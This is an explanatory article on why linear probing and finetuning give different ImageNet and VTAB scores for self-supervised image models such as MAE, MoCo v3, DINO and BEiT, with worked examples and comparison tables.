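# Linear probing and finetuning of self-supervised image models: why the two scores differ and what the evidence shows

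## How linear probing and finetuning score a pretrained image model

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using a task made from the data itself. For example, the network might have to fill in a hidden part of a photograph or give matching outputs for two crops of it. Researchers are usually less interested in this task than in the representation (or features), the vector of numbers that the trained network outputs for an image, because later tasks such as naming the object in the image can start from that vector.

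Researchers use labeled images to measure how good a pretrained model's features are, mainly in one of two ways. Linear probing freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on top of it. Finetuning trains the classifier and the whole network together. The same model can get a mediocre score with one method and an excellent score with the other. The probe gap is finetuned accuracy minus linear probing accuracy. It tends to be wide for models that learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images and narrower for models that learned by matching views of the same image. Researchers disagree about whether a wide gap shows a weakness in the model or in linear probing as a test.

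### The images and the networks

Most of the scores are accuracies on ImageNet-1K, the dataset of an annual recognition contest. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), it consists of 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each labelled with one of 1000 classes. The classes include 120 breeds of dog, so a high score requires telling similar classes apart. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model gives its highest score to the labelled class. Random guessing would get 0.1%. The organisers hold back the test labels, and researchers commonly use the validation set as the test set, as most of the experiments in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did. One percentage point on the validation set is 500 photographs. Self-supervised models often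 pretrain on the same 1.28 million training images without the labels, which are used only for scoring.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, a convolutional network. It slides small filters over the image, so a filter that responds to an ear does so wherever the ear is. Its layers are grouped into blocks, each of which adds its input to its layers' output, $y = F(x) + x$. This makes very deep networks easier to train. After the last block, the network averages the filter outputs over all positions. In the common 50-layer version, the representation is this average, a vector of 2048 numbers.

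*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which has far fewer built-in assumptions about images than a ResNet. It cuts a picture into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels (196 patches for a picture of 224 by 224), and turns each into a vector called a patch token. It also adds a class token, a vector that belongs to no patch. In every layer, an attention step lets each token take in information from all the others, and a small network then processes each token separately. The final state of the class token represents the whole image. ViT-B has 12 layers and 86 million weights, ViT-L has 24 layers and 307 million, and ViT-H has 32 layers and 632 million. Because ViTs have fewer built-in assumptions, they scored a few points below ResNets of similar size when Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained them on ImageNet labels alone,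 without strong measures against memorisation.

### Two families of pretraining

A joint-embedding method trains the network to give matching outputs for two altered views of one image, such as two random crops with shifted colours. Contrastive methods, which are one kind, also push the outputs for different images apart. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, built a forerunner by treating every training image as a class of its own. Their network scales each feature vector $v$ to length 1 and gives it the probability

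$$P(i \mid v) = \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot v/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j \cdot v/\tau)}$$

of being image number $i$, where $v_j$ is the stored vector of image $j$ and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the probability concentrates. Training raises the probability of the right image, which pulls $v$ towards that image's stored vector and away from everyone else's. The hope is that similar-looking images, and so images of the same kind of thing, end up near each other.

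Reconstruction methods hide part of the image and train the network to predict it. Chen, Radford and colleagues, in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, predicted pixels one at a time, much as a language model predicts the next word. The masked autoencoder (MAE) is central to the argument about probing. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, remove a random 75% of the patches, run a ViT (the encoder) on the remaining 49, and have a small second network (the decoder) fill in the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. After pretraining, they keep only the encoder. Other forms of this approach, which is called masked image modelling, predict tokens or features instead of pixels. MAE hardly needs altered views, whereas the joint-embedding methods BYOL and SimCLR lose 13% and 28% of accuracy when cropping is the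 only alteration. MAE's loss also doesn't compare one image with another.

### The protocols in symbols

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the features that a network with weights $\theta$ outputs for image $x$, and $\theta_0$ for the weights at the end of pretraining. A linear classifier is a matrix $W$ that turns the features into one score per class (a constant 1 among the features takes care of the offset). The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy: convert the scores to probabilities, and take minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label $y$. With $n$ labelled images, the linear probe solves

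$$\min_{W}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(W f(x_i;\theta_0),\, y_i\big)$$

and finetuning solves

$$\min_{W,\,\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(W f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big), \qquad \theta \text{ starting at } \theta_0.$$

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it. They also noted that the probe's training problem is convex, so it has no local minima to get stuck in and the starting value of $W$ does not matter. In finetuning, the starting value of $\theta$ matters a great deal, which is the reason to pretrain. Because finetuning can leave $\theta$ at $\theta_0$, its best possible loss on the training images is never higher than the probe's, but this is not guaranteed for other images.

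The from-scratch baseline uses the finetuning formula with random weights in place of $\theta_0$. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that finetuning and training from scratch optimise the same loss and differ only in their initial weights. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell how much pretraining contributed to a finetuned score. If a network reaches 82% from random weights and 84% after finetuning, pretraining accounts for two points. The baseline also depends on finding a good training recipe, which He and colleagues describe as nontrivial for the large ViTs, whose supervised training was unstable.

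Linear probing has a baseline score that requires no pretraining, because even random features can help the probe. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%.

Partial finetuning lies between the two protocols. The researcher trains $W$ and the last few blocks of the network and leaves the earlier blocks at $\theta_0$. For ViT-L, training zero blocks is linear probing and training all 24 is full finetuning. Another variant finetunes the whole network on few labels, where a good starting point should matter most. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) repeats finetuning with 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels, using the same subsets for every model.

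Nearest-neighbour probing needs no further training. For each test image, it finds the $k$ training images with the most similar features and takes a vote among their labels. Wu and colleagues used $k = 200$ and weighted each vote by $\exp(s/\tau)$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors) and $\tau = 0.07$, so a neighbour with similarity 0.9 counts about four times as much as one with 0.8. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) uses a simple majority vote among 10 or 20 neighbours, whichever number gives the better result.

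Wu and colleagues preferred neighbours because they saw no reason why features learned on one task should let a linear classifier separate the classes of another. On CIFAR-10, a small dataset with ten classes, their features scored 80.8% with neighbours and 75.4% with a linear classifier. This comparison favoured neighbours, because the training loss used the same similarities as the neighbour vote. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) notes that the coordinates of a feature vector can differ in scale. A coordinate with large values then dominates the similarity, while a linear probe can compensate through $W$.

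### What the scores measure

A linear probing score measures how linearly separable the classes are in the frozen features. A finetuned score, compared with the from-scratch baseline, measures how good a starting point the pretrained weights are. A user may care about only one of these properties. Someone who wants to compute features once and reuse them for many tasks needs features that work well without retraining. But if they have a large labelled dataset and enough computing power to retrain the network, they may not care how separable the classes were beforehand.

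Chen and colleagues argued that linear probing helps to separate the quality of the features from the merits of the architecture, and their argument is still persuasive. One finetuned model can beat another because its architecture suits the task better, regardless of pretraining, though the from-scratch baseline partly corrects for this. Probing also takes less compute. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) ranks finetuning as by far the most compute-intensive evaluation. When researchers first finetune on a larger labelled dataset, it estimates that finetuning takes between a fifth and twice as much compute as pretraining.

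The survey *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023) observes that most papers on discriminative methods (roughly, the joint-embedding family) favour linear probing, while most papers on generative methods favour finetuning. The main scores reported for the two families are therefore often not comparable.

The protocols also differ in more than which weights they update. He and colleagues found that linear probing needs a very different training recipe from finetuning. The regularisation that finetuning relies on, such as blending training images together, generally harms a probe, so they switched it off. They also rescale the features before the classifier, which keeps the probe linear because a linear classifier can absorb the rescaling. A published gap between probing and finetuning scores therefore reflects these differences in recipe as well as the difference in which weights are trained.

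Linear probing recipes also vary. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) introduces Bootleg and compares it with I-JEPA, an earlier method that predicts the features of hidden regions. As a check, the paper rescores both methods under I-JEPA's own linear protocol. Bootleg still led by 7.4 to 12.5 points, depending on model size, so the recipe did not explain its lead in this case.

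### Four points that no line can separate

A small example shows how a probe can miss information that the features contain. Suppose a network outputs two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and maps every image to one of the four points $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. The class is the sign of the product $ab$, so $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are positive, and $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ are negative.

A linear classifier computes $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and predicts the class from the sign. The $a$ and $b$ terms cancel when its scores for the two positive points are added, leaving $2c$. The scores for the two negative points also add up to $2c$. Classifying all four points correctly would require $2c$ to be both positive and negative, so a linear classifier can get at most three right. For example, $a + b - 1$ misclassifies only $(-1,-1)$. A probe trained in the usual way does worse. With equally many images at each point, cross-entropy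 is lowest at $w_1 = w_2 = c = 0$, where the classifier gives both classes a probability of one half for every image, so the linear probing score is at chance.

The function $|a+b| - |a-b|$ equals 2 at both positive points and −2 at both negative ones. One hidden layer with four units can compute it, because $|z| = \max(z,0) + \max(-z,0)$. The features therefore contained the class information, but the linear probe did not recover it. If the network had also output $ab$, the probe would have scored 100%, even though the features would have held no more information.

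A linear probe is sensitive to the format of information, and a network can improve the format while it loses information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hex dump, a printout of raw file contents as digits. The hex dump holds more information, but a person who needs to recognize the lion and run can use only the photograph. Alain and Bengio also measured the effect in a ResNet-50 trained with labels. The probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, even though no layer can add information about the input.

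The other protocols would do better on the four points. If the images form tight clusters around the points, nearest-neighbour probing classifies nearly all of them correctly, because an image's neighbours come from its own cluster. Finetuning a last block that contains a hidden layer can also solve the problem.

But success after full finetuning doesn't necessarily mean that the frozen features contained the information needed for the task. Suppose the network had output only $a$. Half the images with $a = 1$ are positive and half negative, so no classifier of any size could beat chance on the frozen features. Full finetuning might still reach 100%, because the network takes the image as input and finetuning can retrain the early layers to preserve $b$.

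A more direct check is to keep the network frozen and train a nonlinear probe, a classifier with one or two hidden layers. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* recommends this when features are not linearly separable, but warns about overfitting. It reproduces an experiment in which such a probe needed only a few epochs (passes through the training images) before training had to stop. A powerful enough probe can fit even random labels, so its score on the training images does not measure the quality of the features.

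Finally, the probe may receive a vector that lacks information found elsewhere in the network's output. If one patch token holds $a$ and another holds $-a$, their average is zero for every image, although either token alone would reveal $a$. With real networks, researchers differ in what they feed the classifier: the class token, the average of the patch tokens, the concatenated class tokens of the last four layers, or the output of an attentive probe, a small trained attention layer that pools the patch tokens. A low linear probing score for a masked autoencoder could therefore mean that the class information is missing from its features, present in a form that a linear classifier cannot use, or located in a part of the output that the probe never received.

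## Reported ImageNet accuracies of contrastive and masked models

Before ViTs, researchers compared joint-embedding methods mainly by linear probing on a ResNet-50. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) lists 69.1% for SimCLR and 71.1% for MoCo v2, both contrastive methods, and 74.4% for BYOL, which is not contrastive. All three were pretrained on ImageNet-1K without labels. A ResNet-50 trained with labels reached 79.3%. Much larger ResNets did better. SimCLR v2 reached 79.8% with 794 million weights, and BYOL reached 79.6% with 250 million.

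These numbers also depend on who ran the experiment. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) reports 70.4% for an improved reimplementation of SimCLR on the ResNet-50. It reports 71.8% for SwAV, another joint-embedding method, compared with 75.3% in the first list. SwAV's score is lower because it was pretrained with two crops per image, without the several small crops it normally adds (multi-crop).

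Finetuned scores from this period often came from finetuning on few labels. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, or about 13 images per class, a finetuned ResNet-50 scored 57.9% after SimCLR v2 pretraining, 53.9% after SwAV and 53.2% after BYOL. With 10% of the labels, the scores were 68.4%, 70.2% and 68.8%, so the spread shrank from 4.7 points to 1.8 and SimCLR v2 went from first to last. A linear classifier on the frozen features of a ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO, a newer joint-embedding method, scored 55.1% with 1% of the labels and 67.8% with 10%, so finetuning wasn't clearly better with so few labels.

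### Five methods on Vision Transformers

DINO, MoCo v3 and the masked methods BEiT, SimMIM and MAE all appeared in 2021. DINO trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated average of itself on another view of the image. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method adapted to ViTs. In BEiT, a separately trained tokenizer assigns each patch one of 8192 codes, and the network predicts the codes of the hidden patches. In SimMIM, the network predicts raw pixels through a single linear layer.

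The scores below come from the papers that introduced each method, and the from-scratch baselines come from He and colleagues. All the models were pretrained on ImageNet-1K images, though BEiT's tokenizer was trained on other images.

| Backbone | Method | Pretraining epochs | Linear probe (%) | Finetuned (%) | Probe gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | From scratch | – | – | 82.3 | – |
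| ViT-B | DINO | 400 | 78.2 | 82.8 | 4.6 |
| ViT-B | MoCo v3 | 600 | 76.7 | 83.2 | 6.5 |
| ViT-B | MAE | 1600 | 68.0 | 83.6 | 15.6 |
| ViT-B | BEiT | 800 | 56.7 | 83.2 | 26.5 |
| ViT-B | SimMIM | 800 | 56.7 | 83.8 | 27.1 |
| ViT-L | From scratch | – | – | 82.6 | – |
| ViT-L | MoCo v3 | 300 | 77.6 | 84.1 | 6.5 |
| ViT-L | MAE | 1600 | 75.8 | 85.9 | 10.1 |
| ViT-L | BEiT | 800 | 73.5 | 85.2 | 11.7 |
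| ViT-H | From scratch | – | – | 83.1 | – |
| ViT-H | MAE | 1600 | 76.6 | 86.9 | 10.3 |

On ViT-B, finetuned accuracy exceeds linear probe accuracy by 15.6 points for MAE and 6.5 for MoCo v3. The two models' finetuned scores differ by only 0.4 points, and neither is more than 1.3 points above training from scratch. Across all five methods, probe scores span 21.5 points and finetuned scores span 1.0. DINO has the highest probe score but the lowest finetuned score, while SimMIM has the highest finetuned score and is tied for the lowest probe score.

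The finetuned scores of the ViT-B models hardly vary, so each model's probe gap is roughly 83 minus its probe score. A wide gap therefore mostly reflects a low probe score and adds little further evidence about the model.

### Where the probe scores come from

*Stare at What You See* (Xue, Gao and colleagues, 2022) lists the five ViT-B probe scores in one table. All five match the original papers, but the table gives MoCo v3's 76.7% as the score after 300 epochs. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* reports 76.7% after 600 epochs and 76.5% after 300. If the finetuned 83.2% belongs to the 300-epoch model, the gap between its probe and finetuned scores is 6.7 points instead of 6.5.

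BEiT and SimMIM both report a linear probing accuracy of 56.7%, apparently by coincidence rather than through a copying error. The BEiT researchers averaged the patch tokens, tried the classifier at different depths and found that the ninth of the 12 layers worked best, training the classifier for 50 epochs. The SimMIM researchers also picked the best intermediate layer, but trained for 100 epochs, and they listed their own 56.7% beside BEiT's. They put little weight on the score because they wanted features that work well after finetuning and had decided not to judge their method by linear probing.

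The BEiT and SimMIM scores are not quite comparable with the rest of the column, because the layer to probe could be chosen for these two models but not for the others. They still scored lowest. MAE's 68.0% and MoCo v3's score both come from the encoder's final output, with MoCo v3 using the class token. DINO's 78.2% comes from the class token joined to the average of the patch tokens (the class token alone gives 78.0%).

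Two papers report linear-probe accuracies for BEiT's ViT-L that differ by 21.4 points. *BEiT* reports 73.5%, using features from the 14th of 24 layers. He and colleagues probed a BEiT ViT-L themselves and got 52.1%. The choice of layer probably explains the difference, because they took MAE's features from the end of the encoder, but they note only that they used their own implementation. The gap between BEiT's finetuning and linear-probe accuracies on ViT-L is 11.7 points with the first figure and 33.1 with the second.

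### Why finetuned scores bunch together

Full finetuning trains every model on the same 1.28 million labelled images, usually for 50 to 150 passes. A ViT-B that starts from random weights reaches 82.3% with those labels and a longer schedule, so the labels can account for nearly all of the finetuned score. Pretraining uses the same images, so it adds no new ones. MAE pretraining still reduces the share of misclassified validation images from 17.7% to 16.4%, or about 7% fewer errors.

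The benefit of pretraining is much larger when labelled images are scarce. On CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small images in 100 classes, a ViT-B scored 48.5% from random weights and 90.5% after MoCo v3 pretraining and finetuning, a gain of 42 points compared with 0.9 on ImageNet. Part of this gain comes from the 1.28 million extra images that the pretrained network had seen, and a better training recipe would probably have raised the 48.5%. Still, the pretraining method and architecture are the same in both cases, and accuracy after ImageNet finetuning shows little of what the pretraining can contribute.

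*MIM-Refiner* (Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues, 2025) compares two ViT-L models, MAE and iBOT, as the number of ImageNet labels grows. It uses iBOT to represent the joint-embedding family.

| Labels | MAE (%) | iBOT (%) | iBOT's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per class | 14.3 | 48.5 | 34.2 |
| 2 per class | 34.9 | 58.2 | 23.3 |
| 5 per class | 56.9 | 66.5 | 9.6 |
| 1% of the training set | 67.7 | 73.3 | 5.6 |
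| 10% of the training set | 79.3 | 79.0 | −0.3 |

MAE needs roughly 128 labelled images per class to catch up, about a tenth of the 1,280 or so in the full training set. Alkin and colleagues explain that masked models spread their attention over the whole image, and that training needs enough labels to shift it to the important regions.

The review *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) observes that MAE and BEiT perform worse than DINO with frozen features but fully catch up after finetuning. It takes this as confirmation that MAE and BEiT learn features of a lower semantic level, closer to texture and further from object categories. Their low frozen scores fit that interpretation, but their finetuned scores are weaker evidence about the features, because with this many labels a network with no pretraining comes within half a point of DINO.

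Some of the differences on ViT-B are also close to the size of random variation. An accuracy near 83% on 50,000 images has a standard error of about 0.17 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 0.24 points if their errors are independent, and less if they tend to fail on the same images. MAE's lead of 0.4 points over MoCo v3 amounts to 200 images. A different random seed could also change this lead, but these tables give only one number per model, so they don't show by how much.

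### Why ViT-L tells more

Without pretraining, ViT-L scores only 0.3 points higher than ViT-B, although it has 3.6 times as many weights. With pretraining, the larger network adds 0.9 points for MoCo v3, 2.0 for BEiT and 2.3 for MAE. Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that the challenge for bigger models is to reduce overfitting. A large network can fit the training labels in many ways, some of which generalise badly, so the starting point for finetuning matters more.

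On ViT-L, MAE's finetuned accuracy is 1.8 points higher than MoCo v3's. That is 900 validation images, or about eight times the standard error under the same rough calculation. MAE makes 19% fewer errors than the from-scratch baseline, and MoCo v3 makes 9% fewer. These results are better evidence than the ViT-B results that MAE's weights are the stronger starting point. MoCo v3's features are still more linearly separable, but its lead in probe accuracy falls from 8.7 points on ViT-B to 1.8 on ViT-L, while the gap in finetuned accuracy grows.

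SimMIM's finetuning scores fit the pattern. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) lists them after 800 epochs as 81.7% on ViT-S (about 22 million weights), 83.8% on ViT-B and 85.6% on ViT-L. The ViT-L score is again well above MoCo v3's 84.1%.

### What else differs between the rows

The epoch counts make MAE's pretraining look much more compute-intensive than it is. In each epoch, MAE's encoder processes 25% of each image, while MoCo v3 processes two full crops. For each training image, MAE therefore encodes the equivalent of 400 full images over 1600 epochs, and MoCo v3 encodes 600 over 300 epochs. On the same hardware, pretraining ViT-L took 31 hours with MAE and 36 with MoCo v3. More epochs would probably not help MoCo v3 much, since doubling them added only 0.2 points to its ViT-B probe score. MAE's probe score was still rising at 1600 epochs, so comparing the two methods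 at the same number of epochs would make its probe gap look wider.

Augmentation can change the probe scores of joint-embedding methods considerably. On ViT-S, after 300 epochs, multi-crop raised DINO's score from 72.5% to 75.9% and MoCo v2's from 71.6% to 73.4%, but lowered BYOL's from 71.4% to 64.8%. MoCo v3, also trained for 300 epochs on ViT-S but with two crops, scored 72.5%, the same as DINO without multi-crop. DINO's lead over MoCo v3 in the ViT-B rows may therefore come more from the extra crops than from the training objective.

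BEiT relied on data from outside ImageNet, because its tokenizer came from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and had been trained on 250 million images. The extra data seems to have made little difference to finetuning. When the BEiT researchers trained a tokenizer on ImageNet-1K alone, the finetuned score after 300 epochs fell from 82.86% to 82.70%. That test didn't include a linear probe.

The table above leaves out masked methods that take their prediction targets from CLIP, because CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images and so gives these methods much more outside information. Xue and colleagues list BEiT v2, which trains its tokenizer with CLIP's features, at 80.1% for probing and 85.0% for finetuning with a ViT-B, a gap of 4.9 points. Hiding patches and predicting them therefore does not by itself produce a wide gap, and the prediction target seems to matter a lot.

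Finetuning recipes also differ. The MoCo v3 researchers finetuned ViT-B for 150 epochs, mostly with the default settings of DeiT, a recipe for training ViTs on labels. The MAE researchers finetuned theirs for 100 epochs and used smaller learning rates in earlier layers. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that MoCo v3 on ViT-Tiny, a very small network, scored 73.7% when the classifier received the class token during finetuning and 76.8% when it received the average of the patch tokens. That 3.1-point difference is three times the whole spread of the finetuned ViT-B scores, so MAE's 0.4-point lead on ViT-B could easily come from the recipe, although a larger network may be less sensitive to such choices.

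The supervised baseline also varies between papers. For ViT-B trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K, Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported 77.9%, DeiT reached 81.8% and He and colleagues reached 82.3%. DINO's 82.8% is therefore an improvement of 4.9, 1.0 or 0.5 points, depending on the baseline. An experiment in the DINO paper tested whether the additional training time explains the gain. A ViT-B pretrained with labels and then trained on the same labels again reached 81.9%, 0.1 points above DeiT.

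### Results published in 2025

In *Evolved Hierarchical Masking for Self-Supervised Learning*, Feng and Zhang (2025) mask small details early in training and larger parts of objects later. After 300 epochs, their ViT-B scores 66.1% with linear probing and 84.9% with finetuning. The finetuned score is 1.3 points higher than MAE's, and the gap between the two scores, 18.8 points, is also wider.

That comparison warrants caution. The model's finetuned score was 83.8% after 200 epochs and rose 1.1 points in the last 100, whereas the smaller ViT-S gained only 0.5 points between epochs 200 and 400. The paper's comparison table also lists MAE's 83.6% as a 300-epoch result, but He and colleagues needed 1600 epochs to reach it. For ViT-S trained from scratch, the paper reports 71.5%, while DeiT gets 79.9%. The paper's best ViT-S reaches 80.7% after 800 epochs of pretraining, which is 9.2 points above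 its own from-scratch baseline and 0.8 above DeiT's score.

The highest probe score comes from Alkin and colleagues, who briefly continued training masked models with a contrastive loss. This raised the score of a ViT-H pretrained with data2vec 2.0, which predicts features of hidden patches, from 80.4% to 84.7%, then a record for models pretrained on ImageNet-1K alone. The best probe score in the MoCo v3 paper was 81.0%, from a ViT-L with smaller patches and a different normalisation.

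The probing protocol again affects the comparison. Alkin and colleagues let the probe use features from the last four blocks, which gives MAE's ViT-L 77.5% instead of the 75.8% that He and colleagues reported. But a difference of a point or two is too small to explain the refined ViT-H's 84.7%. Only the linear classifier was trained on labels, yet the model beat the 83.1% that He and colleagues got by training a ViT-H from scratch on the same labels. It was still 2.2 points below their finetuned MAE.

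## Two studies from 2019 and 2020 that finetuned the models others had only probed

Researchers argued that linear probing underrates learned representations before the masked autoencoder was introduced. Finetuning could bring out useful features that a linear probe misses, either because the output encodes them nonlinearly or because they are in earlier layers. If so, researchers who rank pretraining methods by probe score may discard the one that would have worked best in practice.

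Two studies were the first to test this broadly. Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, compared 18 methods on 19 tasks. Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, used computer-rendered images so they could produce as many labelled examples as they wanted.

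### The case for limiting finetuning

In *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues had already argued against using full finetuning to evaluate representations, because it tests the initialisation and the optimisation method along with the features. They thought a good representation should work on many tasks with few labels and little finetuning, and they left full finetuning out of their main benchmark.

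They did report it separately for object detection, which earlier papers had often tested with full finetuning. They pretrained ResNet-50s to put shuffled image patches back in order (the jigsaw task). They then trained detectors on the Pascal VOC 2007 dataset in two ways, first with only the last stage of the ResNet and the detection layers trainable, then with all weights trainable. The best jigsaw network had a mean average precision (a detection score from 0 to 100) of 67.1 the first way and 69.2 the second. A network pretrained with ImageNet labels scored 68.5 and 70.5. All five networks in the comparison ranked in the same order both times.

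With a linear classifier on frozen features, the same jigsaw network scored 71.9 on VOC 2007 classification, against 88.0 for the supervised network. It trailed by 16 points here but by less than 2 on detection, and unfreezing the early layers explains little of the difference. Either detection needs different information from classification, or training the last stage was enough to make the information usable.

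For some purposes, the linear probing score is the relevant one. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) studies image generators that learn to match the features of a pretrained encoder. It uses linear probing as its default measure of an encoder's global information because the generator learns from the pretrained features. It finds similar results when it repeats the analysis with finetuned accuracy.

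### Nineteen tasks with 1,000 labels each

Zhai and colleagues define a good representation as one that helps to solve varied, unseen tasks with few labels. If a method $A$ turns a set $D_T^n$ of $n$ labelled images from task $T$ into a classifier, its score is the average over tasks

$$\text{Score}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\text{test accuracy of } A(D_T^n) \text{ on } T\big].$$

The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) approximates this average with 19 tasks, mainly at $n = 1000$. Seven tasks use ordinary photographs, for example of flowers, pets or house numbers. Four use satellite or medical images. The other eight concern the structure of a scene, such as how many objects it contains or how far away the nearest car is. The researchers turned every task into classification so they could treat them all alike.

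Seventeen of the 18 methods pretrain on ImageNet, and the other trains from scratch. Nearly all use a ResNet-50. For each task, the researchers tried two learning rates and two training lengths and reported the median of three runs. They tried the same four combinations for the linear probes.

The table shows mean accuracy over the 19 tasks for 14 of the pretrained methods. Rotation networks learn to predict how far an image has been turned, and relative patch location networks learn to predict where one patch lies relative to another. Exemplar is an early joint-embedding method. A GAN trains an image generator against a discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. The discriminator then serves as the pretrained network. BigBiGAN adds an encoder to a GAN.

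| Pretraining | Linear probe (%) | Finetuned (%) | Probe gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | – | 42.1 | – |
| All ImageNet labels | 57.1 | 65.6 | 8.5 |
| All labels plus rotation | 56.0 | 67.5 | 11.5 |
| 10% of labels | 51.3 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
| 10% of labels plus rotation | 52.6 | 64.8 | 12.2 |
| BigBiGAN encoder | 54.9 | 59.1 | 4.2 |
| Rotation | 46.8 | 59.5 | 12.7 |
| Exemplar | 46.2 | 57.5 | 11.3 |
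| GAN discriminator (with labels) | 42.5 | 35.3 | −7.2 |
| Relative patch location | 41.8 | 50.8 | 9.0 |
| Jigsaw | 40.0 | 51.1 | 11.1 |
| Wasserstein autoencoder (MMD) | 29.7 | 37.3 | 7.6 |
| Variational autoencoder | 28.4 | 37.5 | 9.1 |
| Wasserstein autoencoder (UKL) | 28.1 | 31.9 | 3.8 |
| Wasserstein autoencoder (GAN) | 28.0 | 32.0 | 4.0 |

(The paper's text gives slightly different probe scores for two rows, 57.3% for the supervised model and 43.3% for the GAN discriminator.)

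Finetuning beat probing for every method except the GAN discriminator, even with only 1,000 labels. Zhai and colleagues concluded that linear probing is a poor proxy for how well a representation reduces the need for labels, and that nobody would use it in practice unless infrastructure forced them to. Models pretrained with 10% of the ImageNet labels plus a self-supervised loss trailed the fully supervised model by 1 to 2 points after finetuning, but by 4 to 5 points when probed. The researchers wrote that such methods learn useful representations, "just without linear separability".

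The two kinds of model in that comparison also differ in how many labels they saw. The second and third rows give a cleaner comparison. Adding the rotation loss to fully supervised pretraining raised the finetuned mean by 1.9 points and lowered the probed mean by 1.1. When the researchers used the full training sets of the 19 tasks instead of 1,000 images, the finetuned mean rose by 0.5 and the probed mean fell by 1.3. Choosing between the two pretraining methods by probe score would therefore have meant rejecting the one that finetuned better.

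### How much the two rankings disagreed

The rankings by average score disagree less than the conclusion suggests. The 17 pretrained methods form 136 pairs. Probing and finetuning put 121 of them in the same order and 14 in opposite orders, and the remaining pair ties on the probe. Nine of the 14 reversals involve the GAN discriminator or BigBiGAN.

The discriminator is the paper's main example. It beat jigsaw and relative patch location when probed but lost to both by more than 15 points when finetuned. However, several of its finetuning runs failed. On a texture task with 47 classes it scored 2.1%, which is chance, while a probe on its frozen features scored 34.5%. It also fell to about chance at counting objects and at locating a shape. Finetuning could in principle have left the weights unchanged, so these are failures of optimisation and are weak evidence about the features. Taking the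 better of its two scores on every task gives the discriminator a mean of 44.7%, which is still about 6 points below the finetuned patch methods, so the order does reverse, but by a smaller margin than the table implies.

This discriminator had also seen the ImageNet labels during pretraining, which may be why its features suited a linear classifier. The version pretrained without labels scored 35.7% when probed, below both patch methods, and 44.0% when finetuned. Its ranking against them did not reverse after finetuning.

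Zhai and colleagues relied mainly on individual tasks, where the correlation between the two rankings was often low, particularly for specialised images and scene structure. Some of these low correlations mean little. When grading eye disease from retina photographs, a probe on a variational autoencoder scored 73.5%, while one on the fully supervised model scored 65.1%. Several unrelated methods scored exactly 73.6%, which is probably the share of images with the most common grade. If so, the highest-scoring probes had learned to assign that grade to nearly every image.

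The gap also varies widely between tasks. For the fully supervised model, finetuning raised the score by 1.4 points on pet breeds and lowered it by 1.9 on scene recognition, both close to what the model learned from ImageNet labels. It raised the score by 35.8 points on house-number digits and 38.3 on locating a shape in a black-and-white image. The last two tasks account for nearly half of the model's average gap of 8.5 points.

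The shape and digit results also support the underrating argument to different degrees. A network trained from scratch located the shape in 87.9% of images, more than the finetuned supervised model's 81.0%. A network could learn the task from the labels alone, so the finetuned score is no evidence that the pretrained features encoded the shape's location. On the digits, the from-scratch network scored 59.3%. Exemplar pretraining reached 88.0% after finetuning, so it seems to have added 29 points, yet a probe on its frozen features scored only 37.8%, well below the from-scratch network.

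A poorly tuned baseline may account for most of those 29 points, though. When the researchers tried 100 random settings per task, the from-scratch score on the digits rose to 82.5%, and the from-scratch mean over all tasks rose from 42.1% to 59.2%. That mean is about level with that of the best self-supervised method under the light search. The researchers didn't run the large search on the self-supervised methods, which would presumably have improved too.

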